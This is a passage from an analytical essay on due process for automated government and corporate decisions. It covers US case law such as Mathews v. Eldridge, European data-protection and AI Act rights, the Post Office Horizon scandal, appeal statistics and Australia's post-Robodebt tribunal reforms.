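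However, the later court must be able to reconsider whatever is in dispute. In *Tsfayo v United Kingdom* (2006), a woman had missed the deadline for renewing her housing benefit and asked her council to backdate it. A review board of councillors did not believe her explanation, and their own council would have had to pay if she won. She could go to the High Court, but it could not decide for itself whether she was telling the truth. The European court found a breach of Article 6.

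Australia is not a party to the Convention, but if Article 6 had applied, Robodebt's internal reviews would probably have failed the test in *Tsfayo*, while the tribunal's merits review would probably have passed it. The system might therefore have complied with Article 6 even though the department lost hundreds of cases at an impartial tribunal and kept sending the same kind of debt to everyone else.

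## What must an accused person be told, and who must prove the case?

In the United States, a public agency must usually give reasons and some kind of hearing when it takes away a benefit, though not always before it stops paying. European law gives people a right to an explanation when software makes an important decision about them. These rights help much less if the person cannot see the evidence or has to disprove the claim. American courts have ruled against the use of several algorithms because the people affected could not check the results. In Britain, the Post Office used faulty accounting software to recover money from the people who ran its branches, and criminal courts still presume that computers work properly.

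### Goldberg and Mathews

In the late 1960s, New York City could stop a family's welfare payments after seven days' notice and a chance to reply in writing. The family could have a full hearing only after the payments stopped. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the hearing had to come first, because a family wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while it waited. The city had to tell recipients its reasons and let them speak in person, question witnesses against them and bring a lawyer, although it did not have to pay for one. An impartial official then had to decide the case using only the evidence from the hearing. Justice Black, dissenting, predicted that if the government could not end payments quickly, it would take longer to approve new applicants.

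Six years later, the Court retreated in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). It held that George Eldridge had no right to a hearing before his disability benefits stopped, although a decision after a hearing typically took more than a year. Officials had ended his benefits after considering a questionnaire he had filled in and reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. The Court reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on being poor, and that medical reports were more reliable than the disputed personal facts in welfare cases. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that the Eldridges had lost their home and furniture.

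*Mathews* is still the main test of how much process the US Constitution requires. A court weighs what the person stands to lose, the risk of error under the existing procedure and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

The parties in *Mathews* also argued about error rates, each preferring the figure that helped it. Reviewers had reversed 58.6 per cent of one group of appealed decisions but only 3.3 per cent of decisions overall. The Court replied that bare statistics rarely measure fairness well. It was right to be wary of these two figures, since neither measured how often decisions were wrong.

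### When one error repeats

The judge Richard Posner later expressed the *Mathews* test as a formula. A safeguard is due if:

Δ × V > C

Here Δ is how much the safeguard reduces the chance of an error, V is the person's loss from an error, and C is the cost of the safeguard. Courts rarely use numbers, but an invented example shows why it matters whether they consider one case or all of them. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 findings of $1,000 each, and a flaw in the calculation makes 30 per cent of them wrong.

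| Safeguard | Error rate afterwards | Money saved for the accused | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $400 hearing for everyone | 15% | $1.5 million | $4 million |
| One test of the calculation before launch | 5% | $2.5 million | $100,000 |

A court looking at one person's case might reject both safeguards, because the hearing is worth $150 to that person and costs $400, while the test is worth $250 and costs $100,000. Across all 10,000 findings, however, the test saves people 25 times what it costs. *Mathews* gives some support for this wider view, because the Court said that procedures should suit "the generality of cases" and not rare exceptions. That usually helps the government, since someone with an unusual problem cannot demand a better procedure for everyone, but a flaw that affects thousands of people is not a rare exception.

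The formula fails if the agency counts the revenue it would lose by correcting errors as a cost. In the example, the agency would then put the cost of the test at $2.6 million, including the $2.5 million it had wrongly collected. If the agency gains exactly what the person loses from an error, no safeguard can pass, however cheap.

The Court in *Mathews* accepted saving public money as a legitimate interest. It was concerned about paying ineligible people while they waited for a hearing, because the government might never get the money back. Keeping money that people do not owe is a different interest, and two later rulings suggest it should not count in the government's favour.

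In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), the government had seized a house in Hawaii without warning, more than four years after its owner admitted a drug offence. The Court required notice and a hearing before such a seizure, and said this was especially important because the government had a direct financial interest in the result. The Court cited a 1990 memo urging federal prosecutors to increase forfeitures to meet a budget target.

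In *Nelson v. Colorado* (2017), the state had collected $702.10 and $1,977.75 from two people whose convictions no longer stood. It would return the money only if they brought a separate claim and proved their innocence by clear and convincing evidence. Applying *Mathews*, the Court ruled that Colorado had "zero claim of right" to the money and could not make them prove anything. The case is good authority against keeping money after a reversal, but weaker authority on who must prove a debt that no court has examined, because the Court relied on the presumption of innocence.

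### Three algorithms in court

Idaho's Medicaid programme, which pays for the care of adults with developmental disabilities, used a formula to set each person's budget. When many budgets fell, the notices did not properly explain why, and officials called the formula a trade secret. A lawsuit forced the state to disclose it. Before building the formula, the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its records because of poor data, and the remaining records represented some parts of Idaho much better than others. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge held that the tool was too unreliable to satisfy due process. The judge did not accept that the right to appeal a wrong budget was enough.

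Arkansas replaced nurses' judgment with an algorithm that decided how many hours of home care disabled people received. Gilman reports that the people who sued lost an average of 43 per cent of their hours, and that some went without food or lay in soiled clothes. The Verge reported in 2018 that the court case revealed the software vendor had used a version of the algorithm that ignored diabetes-related problems. A separate coding error affected people with cerebral palsy, and mostly reduced their hours. Someone at an individual hearing would have had little chance of finding either mistake.

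The plaintiffs won in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* because the state had adopted the new rule without properly notifying the public and asking for comments. The ruling stopped the state from using the algorithm but set no standard for its accuracy. Gilman notes that the state then issued an emergency rule so that it could keep using the algorithm.

In Houston, the school district used a private company's software to score teachers by their pupils' test results and could dismiss those who scored badly. The company kept its calculations secret, so teachers could not check their scores. Even when the district found a mistake in a teacher's score, it would not correct it, because recalculating one score could change everyone else's. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge ruled that the teachers' due-process claim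 could go to trial. The company could keep its trade secrets, but if secrecy prevented a fair process, the district would have to stop using the scores to dismiss teachers. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not check.

All three groups had lawyers who could challenge the whole system. In Idaho and Arkansas, the state saved money whenever the software cut someone's care, but neither case depended on that. Lawyers can therefore challenge an unreliable algorithm without proving financial bias, although they still need enough access to show that it is unreliable.

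### Are individual hearings enough?

The law professor Danielle Citron proposed a broader remedy in *Technological Due Process* (2008). One of her examples was Colorado's benefits system, where programmers had coded hundreds of incorrect rules. Citron argued that agencies should keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, release their source code and test their software. She wanted hearing officers to learn how computers make errors and to explain why they relied on a computer's result. She also thought courts should adapt *Mathews*, because finding a programming error in one case can prevent it in many others.

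Frank Pasquale, in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), puts more weight on dignity, which he thinks courts applying *Mathews* have often neglected. He argues that in all but trivial or routine cases, people should be able to explain themselves, have a human decide, receive reasons and appeal. He imagines a state offering disability claimants an extra $20 a month if they let software monitor their social media and end their benefits without appeal. He thinks courts should refuse to enforce such a deal. The state would profit from it if wrongful terminations saved more than $20 a month per claimant.

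Gilman's 2026 article argues that individual hearings alone cannot control automated systems. Most claimants have no lawyer, and many never have a hearing. People accused of food stamp fraud waive their hearing in 44.8 per cent of cases nationally and 67 per cent in Colorado. Some of them may be guilty, but when so many people waive, hearings cannot reliably expose a faulty system. Those who do attend may face a hearing officer who trusts the computer and cannot examine how it works.

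Data bought from private companies can make a hearing even less useful. Gilman describes property searches that the US Social Security Administration bought from LexisNexis to check whether benefit recipients owned undeclared homes. A government audit found that 7 per cent of the results matched the wrong person, while only 4.6 per cent were accurate matches that affected eligibility. LexisNexis said the searches did not have to meet the accuracy standards for credit reports, and the agency relied on this to deny people a chance to contest the findings.

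Other scholars draw different conclusions. Aziz Huq thinks better design and lawsuits against whole systems will do more than human review of individual cases, because a hearing officer is unlikely to notice a flaw in training data. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban defend an individual right to contest AI decisions, partly because it respects people's dignity. Gilman thinks they are too optimistic about hearings but supports combining both approaches, with accuracy requirements before an agency launches a system and hearings to enforce them.

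Her argument is convincing for repeated errors like those in Arkansas. Hearings are still better for settling facts about one person, such as whether a woman opened a letter or understood a question. But an agency that profits from errors would gladly offer everyone a hearing if it knew few would come, so the design requirements should apply before anyone appeals.

### What European law lets people ask for

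Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows software alone to make decisions with legal or similarly serious effects only when a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person has explicitly agreed. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. If it is based on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Article 15 also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

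The EU's Court of Justice widened Article 22 in a 2023 case against SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused a woman a loan because of her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. Otherwise, the bank could have said it did not know how the score worked, and SCHUFA could have said it had decided nothing. The court's reasoning could also apply to a contractor whose fraud score largely determines what a benefits agency does.

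*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman who could not get a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month because she failed an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to know which of her data the company had used and how, in terms she could understand. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending her a complex formula would not. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the information to a court or regulator, which would decide what she could see.

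That is more than a trade-secret claim would have left the teachers in Houston. But a right to information about how the company reached its decision does not by itself make the company prove that the decision was correct. Article 23 also lets governments restrict these rights to protect important financial interests, including taxation and social security, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. An agency could therefore cite its need for revenue to justify telling people less, though the restriction would need legislation and a court could review it.

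The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. Under Article 86, someone seriously affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems can ask the operator to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. Article 86 can apply even if a person made the final decision, which is its main advantage over Article 22 of the GDPR.

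Article 86's start date is open to dispute. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI*. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that this law postponed only particular duties and types of system, and kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. On a plain reading, Article 86 has applied since then, because it is not in the chapter containing the postponed rules. But that chapter also defines which systems are high-risk, and for systems like benefit assessment it starts on 2 December 2027, according to the law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. An operator could argue that nobody can use Article 86 until that date.

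The postponement also weakens the right in practice. Operators must tell people when they use a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, but Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* records that this duty now has a grace period. Until it ends, people may not use their right to ask about a system because they do not know it exists.

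The Act would also not cover some of the systems in the earlier sections. Its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. That almost certainly rules out income averaging, and probably MiDAS's logic trees. The GDPR covers automated decisions of any kind, so it doesn't have this gap.

Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, generally allows organisations to make important decisions by software alone, unless they use especially sensitive data such as health records. Previously, they needed one of three narrow justifications. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them respond, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. Most of the protection now depends on people objecting afterwards, which few of those accused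 in Michigan did.

### Does a human reviewer catch the errors?

European and British law treat a decision differently when a person is meaningfully involved, so it matters whether reviewers change anything. Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could overrule the software but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases, according to Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights group. The low rate may mean that clerks deferred to the software, but they would also rarely overrule it if it was usually right.

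Experiments can separate the two explanations by giving reviewers advice that the researchers know is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Twelve of the 40 suggestions in the main test were wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. Even the very experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions often enough to make their review an unreliable safeguard.

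People may defer to advice whether it comes from an algorithm or a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants, and compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. The civil servants took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them more cautious.

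Evidence from real decisions is also encouraging. Call workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and for a time a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overruling some scores required a supervisor's approval. The workers had other information about the family and could notice when the score did not fit.

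Useful review probably depends most on giving reviewers evidence beyond the computer's result. A reviewer who sees only the result has little to compare it with, and Michigan's staff and Cigna's doctors were in much the same position. An operator that profits from errors can meet a legal requirement for human review while giving reviewers too little time or information to find them. A regulator could test for this by adding known errors to the reviewers' cases and counting how many they catch.

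### Horizon and the missing money

From 1999 the Post Office required subpostmasters, who ran its local branches, to use Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall in a branch, the Post Office demanded that the subpostmaster pay it. The contract made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their negligence, carelessness or error, but in practice the Post Office expected them to pay unless they could explain the shortfall. From 2005 they could not record in Horizon that they disputed it. They had to accept the figure to keep trading, and the Post Office then treated it as a debt.

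If a shortfall existed only because of an error in Horizon, any money the subpostmaster paid to cover it was a gain for the Post Office. The Post Office therefore profited from false positives and could also prosecute people over them.

Lee Castleton ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, England. In 2004 he repeatedly phoned the helpline about shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He could not afford a lawyer for the trial and had no access to Horizon's internal records. In 2007 the judge held that since he had signed the branch accounts, it was up to him to prove them wrong. He lost, and the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him.

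More than 500 subpostmasters later sued the Post Office together. In 2019 the High Court ruled that the contract required the Post Office to prove that a subpostmaster had caused a real loss. In December that year it found that Horizon's errors could create false shortfalls. It also found that staff at Fujitsu, the Post Office's contractor, could remotely change branch records like those Castleton had tried to disprove. The Post Office had long denied that they could.

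Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, reports more than 900 convictions based on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, although other accounts give a similar figure for prosecutions. In May 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash the convictions.

### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record in an English criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1995 the Post Office told the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, that this rule was "somewhat onerous" for prosecutions, as Computer Weekly reported after a freedom of information request. Law Gazette adds that the Post Office worried about cases failing on technical requirements. In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repeal.

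Courts now presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it may not have been. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that once the defence produces such evidence, the burden moves to whoever relies on the record. Producing that evidence is difficult. Computer Weekly argues that in the Horizon cases, the party without access to the system had to show what was wrong with it, while the Post Office, which had access through Fujitsu, had no equivalent duty to reveal faults.

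It is unclear how much the presumption itself contributed. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says that, to its author's knowledge, nobody quoted the presumption in a case against a subpostmaster. Castleton lost because of a rule about signed accounts. Abolishing the presumption would not have helped him much unless he had also got Fujitsu's records of known faults. But a presumption can matter without anyone citing it, because prosecutors who do not have to prove that their software works have less reason to check whether it does.

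Few people support simply restoring section 69. Researchers from the Probable Futures project call both the old rule and the presumption outdated because police now use AI systems that produce probabilities. The ministry warned that the old rule could now cover every text message and email. In January 2025 it asked for views on a narrower reform, which would cover evidence that software generates, such as accounting or fraud-detection results, but not photographs, messages or breathalyser readings.

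The government has not yet changed the law. *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2026) records that in February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed making prosecutors demonstrate that their systems were reliable. In March she proposed a softer version, which would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. The Conservative Lord Keen also thought the presumption had to be removed. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, said the minister seemed to prefer changing court rules to passing legislation. He cited a letter from her saying that France, Germany and India were stricter about computer evidence, and observed that their criminal courts still functioned. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment.

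Court rules may not be able to abolish the presumption. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) listed a discussion of computer evidence and of rules to encourage compliance with the existing conditions for admitting it. But *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which the committee made in June, did not change the part on hearsay, where that discussion belonged. At its *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026*, the committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence was admissible, because that was a matter for common law. The presumption is also common law, so the same reasoning suggests that the committee could require more disclosure but could not abolish the presumption. Parallel Parliament records that Arbuthnot also asked for changes to the civil rules, which would matter more to someone like Castleton, whom the Post Office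 sued for a debt and never prosecuted.

The United States has had similar trouble agreeing on a rule. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) describes a proposed federal rule, Rule 707, that would have applied the reliability tests for expert witnesses to machine-generated evidence even when no expert presented it. Solum (2026), in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, reports that the proposal failed at the public comment stage. Utah adopted its own Rule 707 in March 2026, according to Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026). Neither rule would do much to help someone accused of a benefit debt, because agency hearings generally do not follow courts' rules of evidence.

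### What 168 cases suggest about access to evidence

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) tested whether access to evidence affects whether challengers win legal disputes over algorithms. The study covered 168 disputes from 19 countries between 2012 and 2025, in areas ranging from hiring and credit to government benefits. Stewart recorded whether the challengers had obtained evidence about how the system had treated them, such as its inputs, outputs or logic, and whether they won. A win could be a judgment, a court order, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

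| Access to evidence | Cases resolved | Challenger won |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 51 | 45 (88%) |
| Partial | 58 | 56 (97%) |
| None | 11 | 1 (9%) |

Challengers with full access seem to have done worse than those with partial access because the full-access group includes six cases against online platforms, all of which failed. Stewart attributes these failures to a US law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. Without those cases, the two groups did about equally well.

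Detailed explanations did not seem to help challengers. Among those who had evidence, 94 per cent won whether they received a detailed explanation or none. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost. The one success without evidence came in California, where public outcry and pressure from legislators made the state reverse mass suspensions of unemployment benefits. This was probably the episode Gilman describes, in which software flagged 1.1 million claims as suspicious and the state later cleared more than 600,000 of them.

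Stewart acknowledges that the survey cannot show that access causes people to win. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, judges may order disclosure more readily in strong cases, and people who obtain evidence and find nothing wrong may drop their claims. The overall success rate of 85 per cent suggests these were unusually strong cases. Only 11 cases without access had ended, so one more win would have doubled their success rate to 18 per cent. One person coded every case, and the number of challengers without access who lost is 10 in one of the paper's tables and 12 in another. Government agencies and well-funded public-interest groups had evidence in all 85 of their resolved cases, so money may explain part of the pattern.

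Very few people in the survey won without seeing any evidence, even when the operator had explained itself well. Most people with a small debt cannot afford the lawsuit that would force the operator to disclose its evidence.

Stewart therefore proposes letting people test the system before they sue. Someone with an adverse decision could enter up to 50 altered versions of their data and see whether the result changed, without learning how the model worked. If a trivial change reversed the decision, the operator would have to justify the difference. For fraud detection, only licensed representatives could run the tests, to make it harder for fraudsters to learn how to avoid being caught.

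This could work well for a hiring or credit score, where the person already knows the relevant facts about themselves. It would have helped people who received Robodebt letters less, because they would not have known what to enter for each fortnight without their old payslips.

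## Can appeals correct a system when few people appeal?

Appeals help many of the people who bring them, but they cannot correct a whole system when so few people appeal. In 2024 private Medicare plans refused 4.1 million requests for treatment in full or in part. Patients and doctors won about four in five of their appeals, but they appealed only 11.5 per cent of the refusals, leaving about 3.6 million unchallenged. Simpler notices and legal help can increase the number of appeals, but requiring the operator to correct the same mistake for people who never appealed matters more. Australia rebuilt its tribunal after Robodebt partly for this purpose, but the operator can still avoid a ruling by settling.

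### How often people appeal and win

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that the share of refusals that people appealed varied by insurer, from 1.6 per cent at Kaiser to 19.9 per cent at CVS. Centene reversed 95.5 per cent of the refusals that people appealed.

KFF found that in 2025 the largest private Medicare insurers reversed 67 per cent of appealed refusals. The figure was 47 per cent in Medicaid plans run by private insurers and 43 per cent in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. The private Medicare figure was lower than in 2024, but the fall may not be real, because the newer figure leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers. Insurers don't have to publish the number of appeals, so one that reports a reversal rate of zero may have rejected every appeal or received none.

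Britain's benefits tribunal closed 31,000 cases between April and June 2026, 65 per cent of them at a hearing. Claimants won 60 per cent of those hearings, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). The rate was 67 per cent for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit, and 45 per cent for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. But tribunal hearings have overturned only 3 per cent of initial PIP decisions, according to *Personal Independence Payment* (2026).

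Most of the difference comes from people dropping out. A Personal Independence Payment (PIP) claimant must ask the benefits department to reconsider before appealing. The rates in the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* imply roughly the following.

| Of every 1,000 people refused PIP | 2019–20 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the department to reconsider | 400 | 300 |
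| Still refused after reconsideration | 264 | 222 |
| Appeal to the tribunal | 137 | 98 |
| Win | 104 | 63 |

These figures could mean that the department made fewer mistakes in 2025–26 or that more people with good cases gave up.

In Australia, the tribunal changed 49 per cent of the social security payment decisions that people brought to it in 2023–24, up from 26 per cent the year before. The Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry*, an issues paper from August 2025, gives a likely reason. That year the tribunal decided a number of cases about income apportionment, an old and unlawful way of spreading earnings across benefit fortnights. The increase is therefore weak evidence of how well officials were making decisions in 2023–24.

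### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

The overturn rate can be far above or far below the error rate, as the two invented systems below show. Each refuses 10,000 people and receives 1,000 appeals.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 700 | 250 |
| Appeals against correct refusals | 300 | 750 |
| Reversals | 670 | 200 |
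| Overturn rate | 67% | 20% |
| Error rate | 10% | 50% |

In system A, most people can tell whether they have a good case, and those who do usually appeal. In system B, people who are wrongly refused are often too ill to appeal, or they assume the refusal was correct. Most appeals in system B come from businesses that contest every refusal, including correct ones. An official who judged the two systems by their overturn rates would mistakenly investigate system A instead of system B, where wrongful refusals more often go unchallenged.

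Appeal statistics do set limits on the error rate if we assume that reviewers are always right. Let A be the appeal rate and R the overturn rate. The error rate must then lie between:

A × R and 1 − A × (1 − R)

In 2024, between 9 and 98 per cent of refusals by private Medicare plans were wrong. The lower figure holds if every refusal nobody appealed was correct, and the upper figure holds if all of them were wrong.

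Even the lower limit is uncertain, because a reversal does not always mean the first decision was unreasonable. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked necessary documents. Michigan got a much better estimate of its error rate by reopening fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

### Why people do not appeal

Some people do not know they have been accused, as happened to Deanna Amato. Others do not know they can object. In a 2023 KFF survey, about six in ten insured American adults did not know they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert.

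People who do know may find the process too difficult or frightening. Australian inquiries heard that officials gave inadequate reasons and conflicting information about appeal rights, and sometimes refused people a formal review or steered them to a less formal one. Some people described appealing as harrowing. The agency that pays benefits aims to finish 70 per cent of its formal internal reviews within 49 days, but it does not publish how many people ask for one or how many succeed, so the public cannot see how many give up at that stage.

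Even patients who win an appeal may have to appeal again. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) cites the owner of a chain of American nursing homes, who said he had helped residents appeal up to 12 times to continue their stays, "winning every time". He chairs the board of an industry association and has a financial interest in longer stays, but his account shows how an insurer can make a patient contest nearly the same question repeatedly.

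Simpler notices can substantially increase the share of people who respond. In a field experiment with the US tax authority, Bhargava and Manoli (2015) wrote to 35,050 people who had not claimed a tax credit after an earlier notice. Simplifying the notice raised the share who claimed from 14 to 23 per cent, and displaying the possible payment prominently raised it to 31 per cent. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) studied people summoned to court in New York for minor offences. A clearer form reduced missed court dates by 13 per cent, and text message reminders by 21 per cent. Neither study tested appeals, which are harder than claiming a credit or attending court on a given day.

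A notice should also include information the person can check. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that European data protection law already entitles people to some of the evidence they need, such as the facts on file about them. If a debt notice listed the earnings assigned to each fortnight, a person might spot a mistake that a general explanation of the system would not reveal.

The evidence on legal help is mixed. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) randomly offered help from a Harvard student law clinic to people with unemployment benefit appeals in Massachusetts. Of those offered help, 76 per cent won, compared with 72 per cent of those not offered it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The offer also delayed their cases. Everyone in the trial had already found the clinic, so the trial could not show whether legal help would lead more people to appeal.

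Help may be more useful before the first decision than on appeal. Hoynes, Maestas and Strand (2022) studied applicants for US disability benefits and estimated that having a representative from the start shortened the whole process by nearly a year. Some people who would otherwise have won only on appeal got their benefits at the first decision, and fewer people pursued appeals they would lose. The researchers did not assign representatives at random, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomized trial.

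### Making one appeal count for everyone

Operators can lose appeals for years without changing how they decide. In England, parents who appeal to a tribunal over support for children with special educational needs have won close to 100 per cent of their cases for more than a decade, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies. Councils still refuse around 30 per cent of initial requests, about the same share as before, and appeals have risen from 7.7 to 18.1 per cent of requests since 2016–17. Councils save money when they refuse support, although many appeals are about what a support plan contains rather than an outright refusal.

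The earlier formula shows which changes to an appeal system would affect an operator's incentives most. In that example, only one wrongly accused person in ten appealed and eight in ten of those won, so the operator gained an average of $910 from each false demand for $1,000.

| Change to the appeal system | Reduction in the $910 gain |
|---|---|
| Stop collecting the debt during the appeal | less than $4 |
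| Make the operator prove the debt on appeal, so that every wrongly accused person who appeals wins | $20 |
| Double the appeal rate | $90 |
| Send every finding to the tribunal automatically | $810 |
| After one loss, correct the same error for all 50 people affected | about $905 |

Pausing collection during an appeal costs the operator only interest, which is about $36 on a $1,000 debt at 5 per cent a year over a 37-week wait. The pause can matter far more to someone who needs the money for rent. It also gives people who do owe money a reason to file hopeless appeals, but charging them interest could discourage this.

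Putting the burden of proof on the operator has little effect if it applies only at the hearing, because most people never get that far. It would have much more effect if it applied before the operator made a finding, because the operator could not treat silence as proof and would need evidence about everyone it accused.

Private Medicare plans already have a limited form of automatic referral. If a plan upholds its own refusal on appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer without another application. Medicaid and marketplace plans have no such rule. The health department's inspector general has suggested that the rule makes private Medicare plans review appeals more carefully, which could help explain their higher overturn rate. The types of plan also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the rule is the cause. Someone still has to make the first appeal, and for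 a refusal in Medicare's WISeR pilot, they can do so only after the patient has had the treatment.

Group-wide correction has the largest effect because it needs only one successful appeal. Each wrongly accused person has an 8 per cent chance of both appealing and winning. If 50 people are affected by the same error and act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.92⁵⁰, or about 98 per cent. The operator would then have to refund all 50. But it could dispute which people the error affected, so the tribunal would need access to the operator's records.

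A less demanding rule would require the operator either to follow an adverse ruling in later cases or to appeal it. This would stop new errors of the same kind but would not refund people for old ones. In the early 1980s the US Social Security Administration openly declined to apply some appeals court rulings to anyone except the person who had won. Agencies can fairly object to following every tribunal decision, since members disagree and the first one to hear an issue may be wrong. An agency with that objection has reason to appeal and get an answer, but Australia's welfare department did not appeal after the 431 tribunal decisions questioning income averaging.

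### Australia's new tribunal

The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced Australia's old tribunal on 14 October 2024. Emilios Kyrou, the judge who became its president, had explained in a speech that March how the planned legislation could prevent another Robodebt. Kyrou described five changes:

- The president must tell ministers, agencies and the Administrative Review Council about systemic problems that appear in the tribunal's cases, and summarise this work in an annual report to Parliament.
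- The president can send an important case to the Guidance and Appeals Panel, which has two or three members, including the president or a deputy. Other members must normally take its decisions into account in similar cases, although they do not have to follow them.
- The Administrative Review Council, which monitors the whole system of challenging government decisions, has returned. It lost its funding in the 2015–16 budget, the same budget that launched Robodebt.
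- The tribunal can order an agency to attend a hearing.
- The tribunal must publish decisions that the president considers legally significant or important for government policy.

Kyrou thought these powers would have led the tribunal to confront Robodebt by March 2017, when Terry Carney ruled against averaging. The president could have found the next case about averaging and sent it to the panel. The department would have had to attend, and the tribunal would have had to publish the panel's decision. If the department had ignored that decision, it would have repeatedly lost the same argument in front of members who knew what the panel had decided.

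Parliament then made this less certain by changing the bill. The original version gave welfare claimants one hearing and let them apply to take important cases to the panel. Legal aid groups feared that people without lawyers would lose a valuable second chance, so the final law kept two rounds of review. But it barred claimants and the department from applying to the panel in social security cases. Only the president can refer those cases, so a claimant who spots a flaw affecting thousands of people can't get it before the panel unless the president notices it too.

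The department is also absent from the first hearing unless it asks to take part or the tribunal orders it to. Advocates like this because it makes hearings less intimidating. However, the Administrative Review Council notes that the new law narrows an absent agency's duty to help the tribunal. Publication now makes important rulings easier to find, but an absent department may have less duty to tell the tribunal about other rulings. The department failed to mention such rulings during Robodebt.

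### Settling to avoid a ruling

An agency can prevent a panel ruling by giving the claimant what they want. Suppose 10,000 people each have a $1,000 debt based on the same doubtful method, and one of their cases reaches the panel. The agency could cancel that person's debt and pay them $5,000. This would cost $6,000, while losing could put $10 million at risk. The claimant would have good reason to accept, and the tribunal would probably approve the agreement without deciding whether the method was lawful. Group-wide correction would strengthen the agency's incentive to settle, because it raises the cost of losing a single case.

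Kyrou acknowledged that the department could have escaped a ruling on Robodebt in this way, but said the president could still have warned ministers and asked the Council to investigate. Those steps would have made the problem harder to hide, but they would not have cancelled anyone's debt. A stronger rule would let the panel answer the legal question even after the individual case had settled.

Settlements were already common under the old tribunal. The Council's figures show that about half of all second reviews in social security cases ended in agreement in 2023–24. In total, 81 per cent ended without a tribunal decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman describes these cases as settled, but some ended because the claimant withdrew.

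The department can have innocent reasons to settle. It takes part in second reviews, so it can explain its decision and learn what evidence is missing. It may also accept part of a debt when the person cannot afford the rest. Carney warned lawmakers, however, that the department could use negotiation to keep adverse rulings from becoming public. The Ombudsman could not establish why so many cases settled, because he did not interview people who had appealed or review their applications. None of the four agencies he examined in 2024 emphasised monitoring and analysing settled cases. He recommended quarterly reports to senior managers on trends in tribunal outcomes, including settlements.

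He also found that agencies rarely used test cases, in which both sides ask for a ruling on an unclear point of law. Australia's tax office has long had a formal programme for them. The Ombudsman suggested that other agencies could pay for the claimant's lawyer so that the tribunal hears a proper argument from each side.

### The first year of the new powers

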